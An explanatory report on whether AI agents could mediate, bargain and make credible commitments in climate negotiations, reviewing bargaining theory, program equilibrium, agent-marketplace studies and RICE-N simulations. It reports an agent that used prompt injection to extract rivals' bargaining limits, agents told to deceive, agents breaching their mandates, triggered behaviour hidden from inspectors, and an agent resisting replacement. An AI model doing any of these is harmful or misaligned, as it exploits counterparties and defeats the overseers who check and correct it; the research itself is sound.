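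The two sides agree to a closure only when the payer's true value exceeds the owner's true cost by at least 1/4. Closure is worthwhile half the time, but they agree to it only 9 times in 32, or about 28 per cent. The worthwhile deals they miss are those with the smallest gains. A gap of size *g* between value and cost has a probability density of 1 − *g*, so the average gain from making every worthwhile deal would be the integral of *g*(1 − *g*) from 0 to 1, which is 1/6. Starting the integral at 1/4 gives 9/64. The two sides therefore capture 27/32 of the possible gains, or about 84 per cent.

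In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no bargaining procedure can do better in this case. They also proved a general theorem about a buyer and a seller who each know only what the item is worth to themselves, so neither can be sure that a trade is worthwhile. If both are free to walk away and nobody else puts in money, no procedure can guarantee that they make every worthwhile trade.

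The mediator could try to reward honesty by charging the payer whatever cost the owner reported and giving the owner whatever value the payer reported. Neither side's report would then affect its own price, so neither could gain by lying. In the example, however, the mediator would collect 0.4 from the payer and give 0.6 to the owner. It would have to cover the 0.2 difference itself, which equals the entire gain from the deal. The average shortfall would be 1/6, equal to the average gain from closing every worthwhile deal, and no other set of payments that closes all those deals can reduce it.

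### An AI mediator that hears both sides

Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem still applies when both sides confide in a trusted AI mediator, because the proof already covers mediators who are perfectly discreet and impartial. Encryption and secure hardware could reassure a government that its figure would never leak, which would remove one reason for withholding it. But the government would still get a better price by giving the mediator a false figure.

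An AI mediator could do better if it checked the figures instead of asking for them. The cost of closing a coal plant depends partly on fuel contracts, debts, wages and the price of replacement power, and software could go through those records cheaply. Owners with high costs would have a reason to share their records, so refusing would start to suggest that an owner's costs were low. The value of closure to the payer is harder to check, because much of it depends on what the payer's leaders and voters care about. Some governments would also refuse an inspection for security reasons.

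Bargaining over many plants at once would also help. Suppose a mediator knows from past experience that about 20 of a country's 100 coal plants are very expensive to close, but not which ones. It could let the country claim a high cost for only 20 plants. The country would then do best to claim it for the plants that really are expensive to close. Human diplomats could in principle do the same, but an AI system could handle the hundreds of linked decisions more easily. The method fails if the mediator is wrong about the number of expensive plants.

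A rich outsider could also cover the shortfall, or the parties could agree to penalties for lies discovered later. But with nearly 200 countries, the temptation to understate benefits can become stronger. If each country pays towards a joint project according to the benefit it reports, a country that understates its benefit will reduce its own bill and hardly affect whether the project goes ahead.

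*Escaping the Multipolar Trap in Global Climate Negotiations* (Thiessen, Bunzl and Beaumont, 2026), a report for the Toda Peace Institute, describes a trial of a climate mediator of this general kind. The mediator was Smartsettle Infinity, a negotiation program based on ideas from Ernest Thiessen's doctoral research. It searches for packages that suit everyone, using preferences that each party enters in private. The trial divided the world into six blocs: the Global North, China and Russia, emerging high emitters, the Global South, small island states and the least developed countries. AI agents played the blocs. The researchers supervised the agents' preferences and based them on public statements and economic data.

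The blocs bargained over emission cuts, penalties for missing them, technology sharing, verification and money. Each bloc's preferences specified how satisfied it would be with every possible outcome on each issue and how much that issue mattered to it. After three rounds of blind bidding, the program reached a provisional agreement. It then searched for changes to that agreement that would increase the gain for whichever bloc benefited least from them.

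The final package left all six blocs better off than the provisional agreement. Thiessen and colleagues put the total benefits at close to $1 trillion a year, about 30 per cent more than before the final search. The package cut emissions by 6.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, about 12 per cent of the world total. It also included a climate fund, financed largely by a small tax on currency trades. When the researchers removed the fund, they could no longer find a package good enough for the Global South and acceptable to the other blocs.

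All of this assumes that the parties describe their preferences honestly. Thiessen and colleagues write that the program rewards accurate answers rather than posturing, but they report no test in which a bloc misrepresented its preferences. A simplified version of their rule shows why such a test matters. Suppose two countries start from the same position, would each gain 50 from a treaty, and have another 100 in climate funds to divide. The rule makes the smaller total gain as large as possible, so each country gets 50 from the fund and gains 100 in total. If the first country claims it would gain only 10 from the treaty, the rule gives it 70 from the fund, because both countries then appear to gain 80. The first country actually gains 120, while the other gains 80.

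Hiding each bloc's answers from the others makes it harder for a bloc to work out how far to exaggerate, but countries already know a lot about one another. The researchers also used public statements, which governments often write with negotiations in mind, so a real government's private limits could be quite different.

The simulation also assumes that all countries take part and introduce their policies at the same time. Thiessen and colleagues call the result "coalition-proof", but they did not model what happens if only some countries agree. In Barrett's analysis, the treaty fails because a country can do better by staying out while the others cut emissions. The simulation is useful evidence that a good package can exist when blocs bargain over several issues together, and that money for poorer countries may be essential to it. It provides little evidence about whether countries would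 reveal the information the program needs.

### How well today's agents bargain

Researchers have tested AI agents mostly in negotiations over shopping, rent and job offers. These negotiations are much simpler than a climate summit, but they show whether the agents can find good deals and look after the people they represent.

AI agents have trouble finding the right partner for a deal. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft in which some AI agents shopped on behalf of customers and others responded on behalf of businesses. In the larger version, 100 customers looked for particular dishes or services among 300 businesses. A purchase counted as useful only if it met all of the customer's requirements, such as live music or outdoor seating, and the researchers measured how much value customers got for their money.

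When the software gave each shopping agent the three best matches, the best models scored close to the maximum. Scores fell with ordinary search results, but most of the leading commercial models still beat a simple strategy of choosing the cheapest business that sold the right items.

When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, customer welfare fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. They also tended to accept the first offer, which Bansal and colleagues estimate made a fast response 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as a better offer. The researchers suspect that the design of their agents and market explains part of this, and newer models may search more carefully. Still, Krier's argument depends on agents getting better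 results when they have more possible deals to choose from.

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition, run by researchers at MIT, in which people around the world wrote instructions for a negotiating agent. An early version of the study covers 253 participants and about 120,000 negotiations. The published version covers more than 180,000 negotiations, according to *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, an article by Dylan Walsh for MIT's business school. Every agent negotiated with every other over a rental contract, a job offer and the price of a chair. All the agents ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, so the differences between them came from their instructions.

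Agents with friendly, sympathetic instructions reached agreement more often. This helped them earn more overall in the rental and job negotiations, where the two sides could trade one issue for another. But they tended to get a smaller share of the deals they made than other agents did. Domineering agents got a larger share of their deals but reduced the total value for both sides. The researchers did not assign warmth at random, so people who wrote friendly instructions may also have written instructions that were better in other ways.

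The overall winner's instructions made it work through its goals, its limits and the other side's likely priorities before it made an offer. It reached agreement in 81 per cent of its negotiations and ranked near the top for the value it created, the share it kept and the impression it left. Climate packages also depend on trading concessions on issues that countries value differently, so this kind of preparation might help there too.

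The agent that was best at claiming value for itself used prompt injection, hiding commands in its messages that got other agents to reveal their bargaining positions. It then pressed them whenever they offered less than they had shown they could. Other agents rated it among the worst to deal with. A government that tells its agent the worst terms it would accept takes a similar risk, because another agent could extract that limit. This might even lead to more deals, since the limit would no longer be private, but on much worse terms for the side that revealed it.

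AI agents can also fail to follow their mandates. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models haggle over 50 real products, including cars, electronics and houses. They gave both agents the retail price, but gave only the seller the wholesale cost and only the buyer its budget. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget most often, in about 12 per cent of cases, while most of the stronger models did so in less than 3 per cent. Some buyers with large budgets told the seller how much they had, against their instructions, and then paid more than the retail price. Others kept demanding discounts after the seller had named its lowest price, until the talks reached the 30-round limit.

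### When one side has the better agent

The same study measured how much a weaker agent loses when it negotiates with a stronger one. Zhu and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 as the strong agent and three less capable models as the weak ones. They compared 39 deals that every pairing completed. A weak agent selling to a strong one received 9.5 per cent less on average than a strong seller would have, and 14 per cent less in the worst case. Weak agents buying from a strong one paid up to 2 per cent more. The agents were negotiating only over price, so any gain for one side was an equal loss for the other.

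Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 experiment in which AI agents traded real goods for 69 of the company's employees. Claude interviewed the employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and the agents then traded in an online marketplace without consulting them again. In the version whose deals the employees carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees rated the deals at about 4 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. The interviews lasted less than ten minutes, and one agent bought an employee the same snowboard he already had.

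The company also ran three other versions of the market. In two of the four, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then its most advanced model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku sold a broken bicycle for $38, and Opus sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $65. The table compares the average effects with those in the haggling study.

| Weaker agent's role | Zhu and colleagues | Project Deal |
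|---|---|---|
| Selling | Received 7% to 14% less | Received $2.68 less per item |
| Buying | Paid 1% to 2% more | Paid $2.45 more per item |

The mean price in Project Deal was about $20, so the weaker model, Haiku, cost its users roughly 12 or 13 per cent per item. Employees with Opus also completed about two more deals each. Some of that advantage may have come from finding trades that Haiku missed, rather than from taking money from Haiku's users.

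The employees hardly noticed the difference, and gave almost the same fairness ratings to deals made by the two models. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference once Anthropic accounted for sellers' asking prices. The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, so a market of strangers or rival governments might produce larger gaps, or make people check their deals more carefully.

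Both studies suggest that a poor country with a weaker agent would get worse terms from a rich one, and might not realise it. Krier suggests that governments or charities could provide basic agents for people who cannot afford them, much as courts provide public defenders, and he notes that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. But the two models in Project Deal came from the same company and generation, and the gap between them still changed prices, so a basic agent would have to be close to the best available. Poor countries might be able to share the cost of one, since many already negotiate as a bloc, but they would have to agree on its mandate.

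Giving both sides equally good agents would not give them equal bargaining power. Jared Curhan, who worked on the MIT competition, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when the imbalance of power is extreme, because a side with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating however badly the other treats it. A small island state that needs money for sea walls is in that position. A better agent could find it a better package, but the state would still be unable to wait.

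Checking a deal before signing may be easier to arrange. A ministry could simulate the same negotiation with several models and compare the terms, as Anthropic did with its four markets. Without that comparison, the bicycle's owner would have had no reason to think $38 was a bad price.

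## Whether AI agents can make promises that hold

Suppose closing a coal plant would cost the home government $400 million and be worth $600 million to a foreign government, which agrees to pay $500 million for the closure. If the foreign government pays first, the home government can keep the money and leave the plant open, and if the plant closes first, the foreign government can refuse to pay. Each would be $100 million better off if both kept their word, but neither wants to go first. Neither can make a credible commitment, which is a promise that others have reason to trust even when its maker would gain by breaking it.

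AI agents might be able to make promises that hold. A government cannot check what a foreign minister really intends, but it could in principle read the software that will make the other side's decision. This is the best theoretical argument for letting AI agents negotiate with each other directly.

### Why rational leaders still go to war

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when war harms both sides and they could instead agree beforehand on the outcome it would produce. He found two convincing reasons why rational leaders might fail to do so. Private information can stop them from finding a deal. They may also face a commitment problem, in which both sides know of a deal they prefer to war, but at least one of them would gain by breaking it.

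Fearon illustrates the commitment problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise to leave him alone. Meeting repeatedly doesn't help, because a gunslinger who is killed after trusting the other cannot retaliate.

The same can happen to two countries if attacking first brings a large advantage. Suppose they are dividing territory worth 100. The winner of a war would take all of it, but fighting would cost each country 20. Country A would have an 80 per cent chance of winning if it attacked first, but only 30 per cent if country B did. A can expect 80 minus 20 from attacking first, so it needs at least 60 to stay at peace. B can expect 70 minus 20, so it needs at least 50. Together they need 110, but there is only 100 to divide. If war cost each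 of them 30, they would need 50 and 40, and any division that gave A between 50 and 60 and B the rest would hold.

Fearon doubts that the advantage of attacking first is often large enough to rule out peace altogether. He notes that even in July 1914, when European leaders held extreme views about this advantage, they did not reason that one side would always want to attack. He thinks the advantage usually makes war more likely by leaving fewer deals that both sides would keep.

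Gawdat's two AI armies could agree within a microsecond not to attack each other, but each would still need a reason to believe that the other won't attack a microsecond later. The race to build AI may also create a commitment problem, because a state about to fall far behind would have little reason to trust the winner's promises. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a forum post that builds on Fearon's work, argues that such problems add to a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence.

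### Programs that read each other

Moshe Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, showed how software could solve a commitment problem. Take two countries that can each cut emissions at a cost of 3, where each cut is worth 2 to both of them. This is a prisoner's dilemma with the following payoffs:

| | The other country cuts | The other country does not cut |
|---|---|---|
| **You cut** | You get 1 | You get −1 |
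| **You do not cut** | You get 2 | You get 0 |

In Tennenholtz's version, each country gives a shared computer a program that chooses on its behalf, and each program can read the other before choosing. Suppose both countries submit this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, cut. Otherwise, do not cut." The programs match, so both countries cut and get 1. If one country submits a different program, the other country's program does not cut, so the country that switched gets 0 at best.

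Neither country can gain by changing its program, so this is a program equilibrium, a stable outcome of a game in which each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs before it acts. It works even if the countries meet only once. The threat is credible because the program carries it out automatically. However, two programs that never cut emissions would also be in equilibrium, so the method makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

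Cooperation that requires an exact match between programs is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one program's code would end cooperation, even though the comment doesn't change how the code runs. Two governments that wrote the same rule in different programming languages would also fail to cooperate.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a program called FairBot that relies on proof instead of matching. FairBot reads its opponent's program and looks for a mathematical proof that the opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. No opponent can exploit FairBot as long as its rules of proof are sound.

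Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, even though each seems to need a proof about the other first. This follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem. By this theorem, if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. Take the statement "both FairBots cooperate". If it were provable, each FairBot would find a proof that the other cooperates, and so would cooperate too. The system can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that both FairBots cooperate, which is the proof each of them needs.

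This works even when the two FairBots are written in different languages. A real computer can only search for proofs up to a certain length, but the result still holds if the limit is high enough. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) contains computer-checkable proofs about such limited programs.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could defect without being punished. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against programs that always cooperate. A PrudentBot would therefore give nothing in return to a country that promised to cut its emissions whatever others did.

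Barasz and colleagues call the perfectly reliable exchange of code artificial, warn that the computations might take impossibly long, and say that applying their theory to governments would not be straightforward.

### A program for 100 countries

Tennenholtz proved a similar result for any number of players. This covers the game where each of 100 countries can abate, which costs it 2.5 and gives every country a benefit of 1. The countries could all submit this program: "Abate if all 100 countries run this program. Otherwise, do not abate." All 100 then abate and get 97.5 each. If one submits a different program, the other 99 do not abate and it gets 0.

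Barrett's treaty could keep only three members, because a larger group would go on cutting emissions after one country left. The program removes that choice, which in theory eliminates free-riding.

But one faulty program, coup or stubborn parliament would also stop abatement everywhere. The countries could instead require only 90 to take part, though each absence the program tolerates would let one more country free-ride. If all 100 ran the program, any one of them could leave and get 99 instead of 97.5. Countries would keep leaving until exactly 90 remained. Those 90 would get 87.5 each, and the ten outside would get 90 each.

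Tennenholtz's theorem also doesn't determine which deal the programs will enforce. The countries could just as well submit a program that excuses one of them by name, which would give that country 99 and the others 96.5. Every country would like to be the one excused. Barasz and colleagues leave this kind of bargaining as an open problem. They find it easier to imagine two agents agreeing to cooperate than three agreeing on how to divide a prize, even if all the agents can read each other's code.

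### The race to commit first

A program equilibrium assumes that no country can commit before the others have written their programs. Suppose one country publishes a program that never abates, and the others believe it can't be changed. They can keep the program that requires all 100 countries to take part and get 0 each, or write a new one for the remaining 99 and get 96.5 each. If they write a new one, the country that committed first gets 99, 1.5 more than if it had joined.

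Other countries would notice this and do the same. The race could go on until 97 countries had committed to staying out, leaving Barrett's treaty of three. If 98 countries committed at the same moment, the last two would lose by abating, so they wouldn't abate and everyone would get 0.

Committing early can also help. If 99 countries had already published programs that required all 100 to take part and could not be changed, the last country would get 0 by staying out, so it would join. The result depends on who commits first, and faster agents would leave governments less time to respond. A government that feared that others would commit first might let its agent make a permanent promise before anyone had checked the terms.

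The countries could discourage the race by agreeing in advance never to adjust to a holdout. But if one country stayed out anyway, each of the other 99 would have to give up 96.5 to keep to the rule. The same kind of sacrifice made the threats in Barrett's repeated game hard to believe.

A milder rule could work with much smaller losses. For every country that stays out, the program would pick two others at random to stop abating as well. With one holdout, 97 countries abate. The holdout gets 97, slightly less than the 97.5 it would get by joining. The other 99 get about 94.6 on average, compared with 96.5 if they all kept abating. A second holdout would leave 94 countries abating and would get 94, slightly less than the 94.6 it could expect by staying in. The rule still has to be in place before the first country commits to staying out, but enforcing it lowers the others' payoffs by only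 about 2 each.

### Conditional climate laws

In *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments (Track 2)*, Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues (2023) propose the Conditional Commitment Mechanism, a way for countries to make conditional promises through their own laws.

The idea comes from the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact in the United States. States that join the compact pass a law promising their presidential electors to the winner of the national popular vote. The laws take effect only when the states that have passed them control a majority of the electoral votes, 270 out of 538. A state can therefore join early and keep awarding its electors as before until enough others have joined.

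In the climate version, a country passes a law that says how much it will do if other countries do enough. The law can include several offers, such as a modest emissions cut for a modest global effort and a deeper cut for a larger one. A fixed calculation then finds the largest set of actions that satisfies all the laws, and each country must do at least its part. The offers can also cover tariffs or payments into a fund.

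In an example with invented numbers, country A passes a law offering to cut one billion tonnes of carbon for every two billion that the world cuts, up to 10 billion. Countries B, C and D pass laws offering to cut 8 billion each if the world cuts at least 30 billion. The offers total 34 billion tonnes, which meets every condition, so all four laws take effect without a treaty. If D repealed its law, the other three countries' offers would total at most 26 billion. B and C would no longer have to cut anything, and A would not either, because it promised only to match others' cuts.

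Heitzig and colleagues note that the result can be seen as a program equilibrium in which the laws are the programs. They recommend offers that rise gradually with what others do, rather than in large steps. If a recession led one country to reduce its offer, the others' obligations would shrink a little instead of collapsing.

The race to commit first remains a problem. Heitzig and colleagues say that countries with faster legislatures could gain an advantage by setting the agenda. They hope early movers will use that advantage to set a good example, but a parliament could just as quickly pass a law that offers very little. Countries that already cut emissions unconditionally would be at a disadvantage because they have less left to offer.

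Heitzig and colleagues entered their mechanism in the AI4ClimateCooperation challenge, a contest to design rules for climate negotiations between AI agents in a simulator called RICE-N. The agents trained together through multi-agent reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that rewards each agent for its own results. Heitzig and colleagues called their RICE-N results promising but "mixed and somewhat inconclusive", and chose not to use them as evidence for the mechanism.

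Heitzig and colleagues also tried a much simpler game with two countries. The best outcome was for both to cut emissions by 60 per cent, but without a deal each would cut 30 per cent. They could reach the best outcome if each offered to cut 60 per cent on condition that the average cut was 60 per cent. The agents got only about half of the possible gain. Heitzig and colleagues blame the learning method that the contest supplied, because each agent treated the other as part of its surroundings even though the other was learning too. A simpler method in an earlier study had found the best outcome quickly. Better agents may solve the two-country game easily, but this result shows that agents can miss a good agreement even when the rules would make it hold.

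In the simulations, every country obeyed its own law by assumption. In practice, Heitzig and colleagues expect that compliance would require monitoring and perhaps sanctions, as with any treaty. They suggest that citizens and campaign groups could sue governments that break their promises. Lawsuits might work where courts are independent, but a parliament could usually still repeal the law.

### Language models that read each other's strategies

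To rely on a conditional promise, an agent has to understand it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave language models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each would keep cooperating for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right about 88 per cent of the time. When the researchers replaced the names in the code with random characters, it was still right 84 per cent of the time, so it was mostly following the logic rather than recognising familiar strategies.

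The researchers then had agents based on another model, Kimi-K2, write programs that played against each other. Each agent could read its opponent's last program before writing a new one. The researchers told some agents to maximise their own score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive when it helped. The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often, but their gains against the cooperative ones were moderate.

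Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated what would happen if the more successful types of agent spread through a population, and found that being able to read each other's code was not enough for cooperation to win out. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. In the other game, agents collected coins on a grid, and if an agent took its opponent's coin, the opponent lost 2 points. Agents that maximised their own score replaced both of the other types in that game.

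People have found it hard to write programs that analyse each other. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received their opponents' source code. The top three finishers ignored it and played at random. One difficulty is that two programs that simulate each other can run forever. A later solution gives each program a small chance of cooperating without running a simulation. If that chance is 5 per cent, the chain of simulations ends after about 20 steps on average.

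Glass considers it "hopeless in practice" to prove what an adversary's general-purpose program will do, so he had players publish their strategies in plain English. In each round, a language model read both players' strategies, then followed one player's strategy to decide whether that player would share a pot equally or take it all. The best of the nine strategies was to share only with players who would share in return. Always sharing came eighth, and always taking came last.

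Cooperation required little sacrifice in Glass's game, where a player gained about as much from receiving one share as it lost by giving five. In the 100-country game, a country loses a net 1.5 by abating and gains only 1 when another country abates, so it has to persuade two others to abate before it comes out ahead.

Two of Glass's well-meaning strategies also conflicted. Players using one refused to share with anyone who rewarded selfish players, including those who shared with everybody. Players using the other protected unconditional sharers by refusing to share with anyone who would take from them. When the two met, each player understood the other's strategy and took the whole pot. Countries could have a similar dispute over whether to punish those that keep trading with free-riders.

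Most governments would know much less about each other's agents than the players in these games did. Duclaux and colleagues studied programs with only partial information about their opponents, such as what someone might learn by questioning a model without seeing how it works. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, programs cooperated more when they had more information. With no information about each other, they faced the ordinary game, in which both defect. Even partial checks on an AI agent could therefore help.

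### Checking the other side's agent

In Tennenholtz's game, a shared computer runs exactly the programs the players submit. Governments have no such computer, so each would need some other way to know that the agent it had examined was the one making decisions.

A government could let inspectors examine its model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. The inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of the weights file, a short code that would change if anyone altered a single weight. On a later visit, they could use it to check that the file was the same. But they couldn't tell from the file whether ministers were following that model's decisions or taking advice from another model.

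Inspectors would also need to see the agent's instructions, since the same model can concede a lot under one set of instructions and little under another. The instructions may include the worst terms the government would accept, which it would not want a rival to see. Fearon describes a similar conflict before the 1904 war between Japan and Russia. Russia underestimated Japan's army, but Japan could not correct the mistake by explaining how it planned to win, because that would have made the plan less likely to work.

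An inspection would not have to be very reliable to discourage cheating if punishment were certain. In the 100-country game, a country that secretly ran a different program would get 99 if nobody noticed and 0 if the others found out before they abated. An honest participant would get 97.5, so cheating would not be worthwhile if the chance of discovery were above about 1.5 per cent.

False alarms are a bigger problem. If each honest country had a 1 per cent chance of failing its inspection by mistake, all 100 would pass only about 37 per cent of the time. With o4-mini's error rate of roughly 12 per cent, they would almost never all pass. The countries would have to allow second inspections or use a less drastic punishment.

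Even if inspectors had the right file, they couldn't tell from it what the agent was going to do. FairBot can prove things about another program because that program's behaviour follows from a short set of rules. A language model's weights are billions of numbers, with no readable rule among them such as "abate if all 100 countries abate". Researchers can identify some patterns inside a model, but they can't yet work out from the weights how it will respond to every situation. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also contrast readable programs with "opaque neural weights".

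Inspectors could test a copy of the agent in thousands of simulated negotiations. They would learn much more than they could about a human diplomat, who would remember the first test. But a government could train its agent to behave well until a particular event, such as an election or a fall in the price of coal, and the tests might never include that event. A rival given a copy to test could also search for messages that trick the agent.

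### Replacing the agent after signing

A government could replace or retrain its agent the day after signing an agreement. The other governments would then be relying on a program that no longer made the decisions. Regular inspections might reveal the change but couldn't prevent it.

Letting governments replace their agents would also weaken the threat that keeps countries in the agreement. If one country leaves, the other 99 stop abating because their programs require all 100, and each of them gets 0. Their governments could get 96.5 each by installing new programs that require only 99. A country thinking of leaving can predict this, so it has little reason to fear the threat. Barrett found this renegotiation problem in treaties between people, and it recurs if governments can change their agents.

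A government could try to make its agent impossible to replace, but then it couldn't correct the agent if the agent had misunderstood its mandate or the agreement turned out to be harmful. Few governments would accept that risk for a promise that runs until 2050. An independent agent of the kind Gawdat imagines might resist replacement on its own, but it might also abandon the agreement.

A more practical approach would be for the agents to negotiate the terms and then write them as a short program or law that anyone can read, as the agents in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment did with their strategies. The language model would then not be part of the promise itself. The remaining difficulty is that a program can move money between accounts but can't make a government close a steelworks. Tennenholtz notes that the computer running the programs selects each player's action but need not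 have the authority to carry it out.

Money might be enough to keep some countries in an agreement. Suppose each of the 100 countries pays a deposit of 2 into an account abroad, and the program returns it only if the country abates. A country that stops while the others continue gains 1.5 but loses its deposit of 2, so it does better by staying. Nobody has to know which model the country runs or what the model's weights mean. The countries would still need to agree on who holds the money and who measures the emissions, and a country that never paid a deposit could stay out without losing anything.

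## How AI agents behave in simulated climate talks and shared-resource games

Several research groups have put AI agents in charge of simulated countries, companies or fishing boats and recorded whether they cooperate. Some of the agents are small programs that learn by trial and error to earn a reward the researchers chose, while others are language models that read the rules and decide what to do. These experiments are the most direct evidence available on whether AI agents would make and keep a climate deal.

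### A simulated century of climate talks

*AI for Global Climate Cooperation* (Zhang, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes RICE-N, a simulator in which regions of the world negotiate over their emissions. It extends RICE, a model of the climate and the world economy that Nordhaus helped create. The standard version has 27 regions and covers a century in five-year steps.

An AI agent runs each region. At each step, it chooses what share of the region's emissions to cut, how much output to save and invest, how much to import and export, and what tariffs to charge. Cutting emissions reduces the region's output, while warming reduces output everywhere. The agent's reward depends on the region's population and how much its people consume. It earns nothing directly for protecting the climate or helping other regions.

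The agents learn through multi-agent reinforcement learning. They begin by acting almost at random, and training then makes choices that earned higher rewards more likely. This takes a lot of practice. In one test of the simulator, the agents trained for 40,000 simulated centuries before the researchers measured the results.

The regions can negotiate before they act. Under a set of rules called Bilateral Negotiation, every region sends an offer to every other region, so 27 regions make 702 offers in each round. For example, region A might offer to cut its emissions by 30 per cent if region B cuts by 50 per cent. If B accepts, the simulator requires A to cut by at least 30 per cent and B by at least 50 per cent over the next five years.

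An alternative called Basic Club resembles Nordhaus's climate club. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that a region proposes a rate of emission cuts and the others accept or reject it. Those that accept form a club with a common minimum rate, and outsiders face tariffs that rise with the gap between their own rate and the club's. Nordhaus proposed the same tariff for every outsider.

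Zhang and colleagues found that both sets of rules significantly reduced warming compared with no negotiation, with a minor drop in production. Both also spread the costs of cutting emissions more evenly. According to the survey, the club was self-sustaining in the versions the researchers tested.

Tests were less encouraging for an earlier version of RICE-N, which was the basis for the 2023 contest that Heitzig and colleagues entered with their conditional climate laws. In *Exploring Global Climate Cooperation Through AI*, Marjou, Braud and Fromentoux (2023) compared the contest's default bilateral rules with no negotiation, training the agents from scratch five times under each condition.

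*Dynamic Grouping for Climate Change Negotiation* (Qin, Zhang and Pang, 2023), an entry in the contest, divided the 27 regions into nine groups of three. The groups negotiated with each other, and a group accepted an offer if at least two of its members voted for it. In one version, the groups bargained only over emission cuts. In another, they also agreed on minimum savings rates, and in a third, regions that often disagreed with their group could swap places with similar regions in other groups.

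| Test | Negotiating rules | Warming | Economic result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marjou and colleagues | None | 5.8°C | Total reward 165.5 |
| Marjou and colleagues | Bilateral | 3.0°C | Total reward 152.9 |
| Qin and colleagues | None | 4.5°C | Output 6,608 |
| Qin and colleagues | Bilateral | 1.9°C | Output 4,333 |
| Qin and colleagues | Fixed groups, emission cuts only | 3.9°C | Output 5,922 |
| Qin and colleagues | Fixed groups, cuts and savings | 3.4°C | Output 7,569 |
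| Qin and colleagues | Changing groups, cuts and savings | 3.8°C | Output 7,630 |

Negotiation reduced warming in every case. But the two teams got quite different temperatures from the same simulator even without negotiation, so the figures are useful only for comparisons within each study. The economic cost also varied. In the test by Qin and colleagues, bilateral negotiation reduced output by 34 per cent. It also pushed every region into cutting about 90 per cent of its emissions, which they considered unrealistic.

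The groups seem to have achieved both less warming and more output, but the extra output came with their agreements on savings. Groups that negotiated only emission cuts produced about 10 per cent less than regions that didn't negotiate, while groups that also agreed to save more produced about 15 per cent more than those regions. A region can save more without anyone else's agreement, but regions probably saved little on their own because their reward depended on consumption, whereas the contest scored output.

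Another contest entry, *AI4GCC* (2023), by a team called Below Sea Level, found that tariffs, imports and exports had practically no effect on the contest's climate and economic scores. When plotted, the results of 100,000 simulated centuries fell on just 100 points, which differed only in their savings rates and emission cuts. A tariff could still affect an agent's reward by changing what its people consumed, but rules that relied on trade penalties would have been hard to judge by those scores.

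In the ten-country example, full cooperation left every country 6 better off. In the simulation by Marjou and colleagues, however, total rewards fell by about 8 per cent when the regions negotiated. No region gained, two broke even, and the worst affected lost 27 per cent. Judged by the agents' own rewards, the agreements were a mistake, even though they nearly halved the warming.

Agents that learn to increase their own rewards should have learned to refuse such offers, and Marjou and colleagues could not work out why they didn't. One possible explanation is that each region receives so many offers. Suppose a region has to follow the most demanding offer it accepts. If it rejects each of its 26 offers 95 per cent of the time, it will still accept at least one in about 74 per cent of rounds. Each acceptance affects the region's reward only slightly over a century, so the training might not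 teach it to refuse them all. If so, the rules produced deep cuts without much bargaining.

### What the researchers built in

The first version of *AI for Global Climate Cooperation* (Zhang et al., 2022) points out that no central authority can make countries comply with climate agreements. However, the paper's simulator, RICE-N, enforces the agreements made in it. A region that has agreed to cut its emissions by 50 per cent cannot choose a lower figure until the next round. RICE-N can therefore test whether agents reach a deal, but not whether they would keep it.

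In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation*, Moll-Elsborg, Lassen and Pereira (2026) let agents break their promises. Their simulator has four identical countries and runs from 2016 to 2085. Each year, the countries exchange offers about methane, one of three areas where they can cut emissions. They then choose how much to cut in all three. A country that cuts less methane than it promised receives a penalty, which the researchers set at zero, low, medium or high.

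Countries in this simulator can also spend money to protect themselves from climate damage. Marjou and colleagues had suggested adding a similar option to RICE-N because it gives each region a selfish alternative that doesn't require trust.

Without a penalty, the promises did little to prevent free-riding. The four countries together did worse than they would have if all had made the same fixed effort. The researchers also tested what one country could gain by doing less than that fixed effort. With medium climate damage, its score improved by 0.09, while the other three countries' scores each fell by 0.09. Raising the damage from warming did not remove this incentive.

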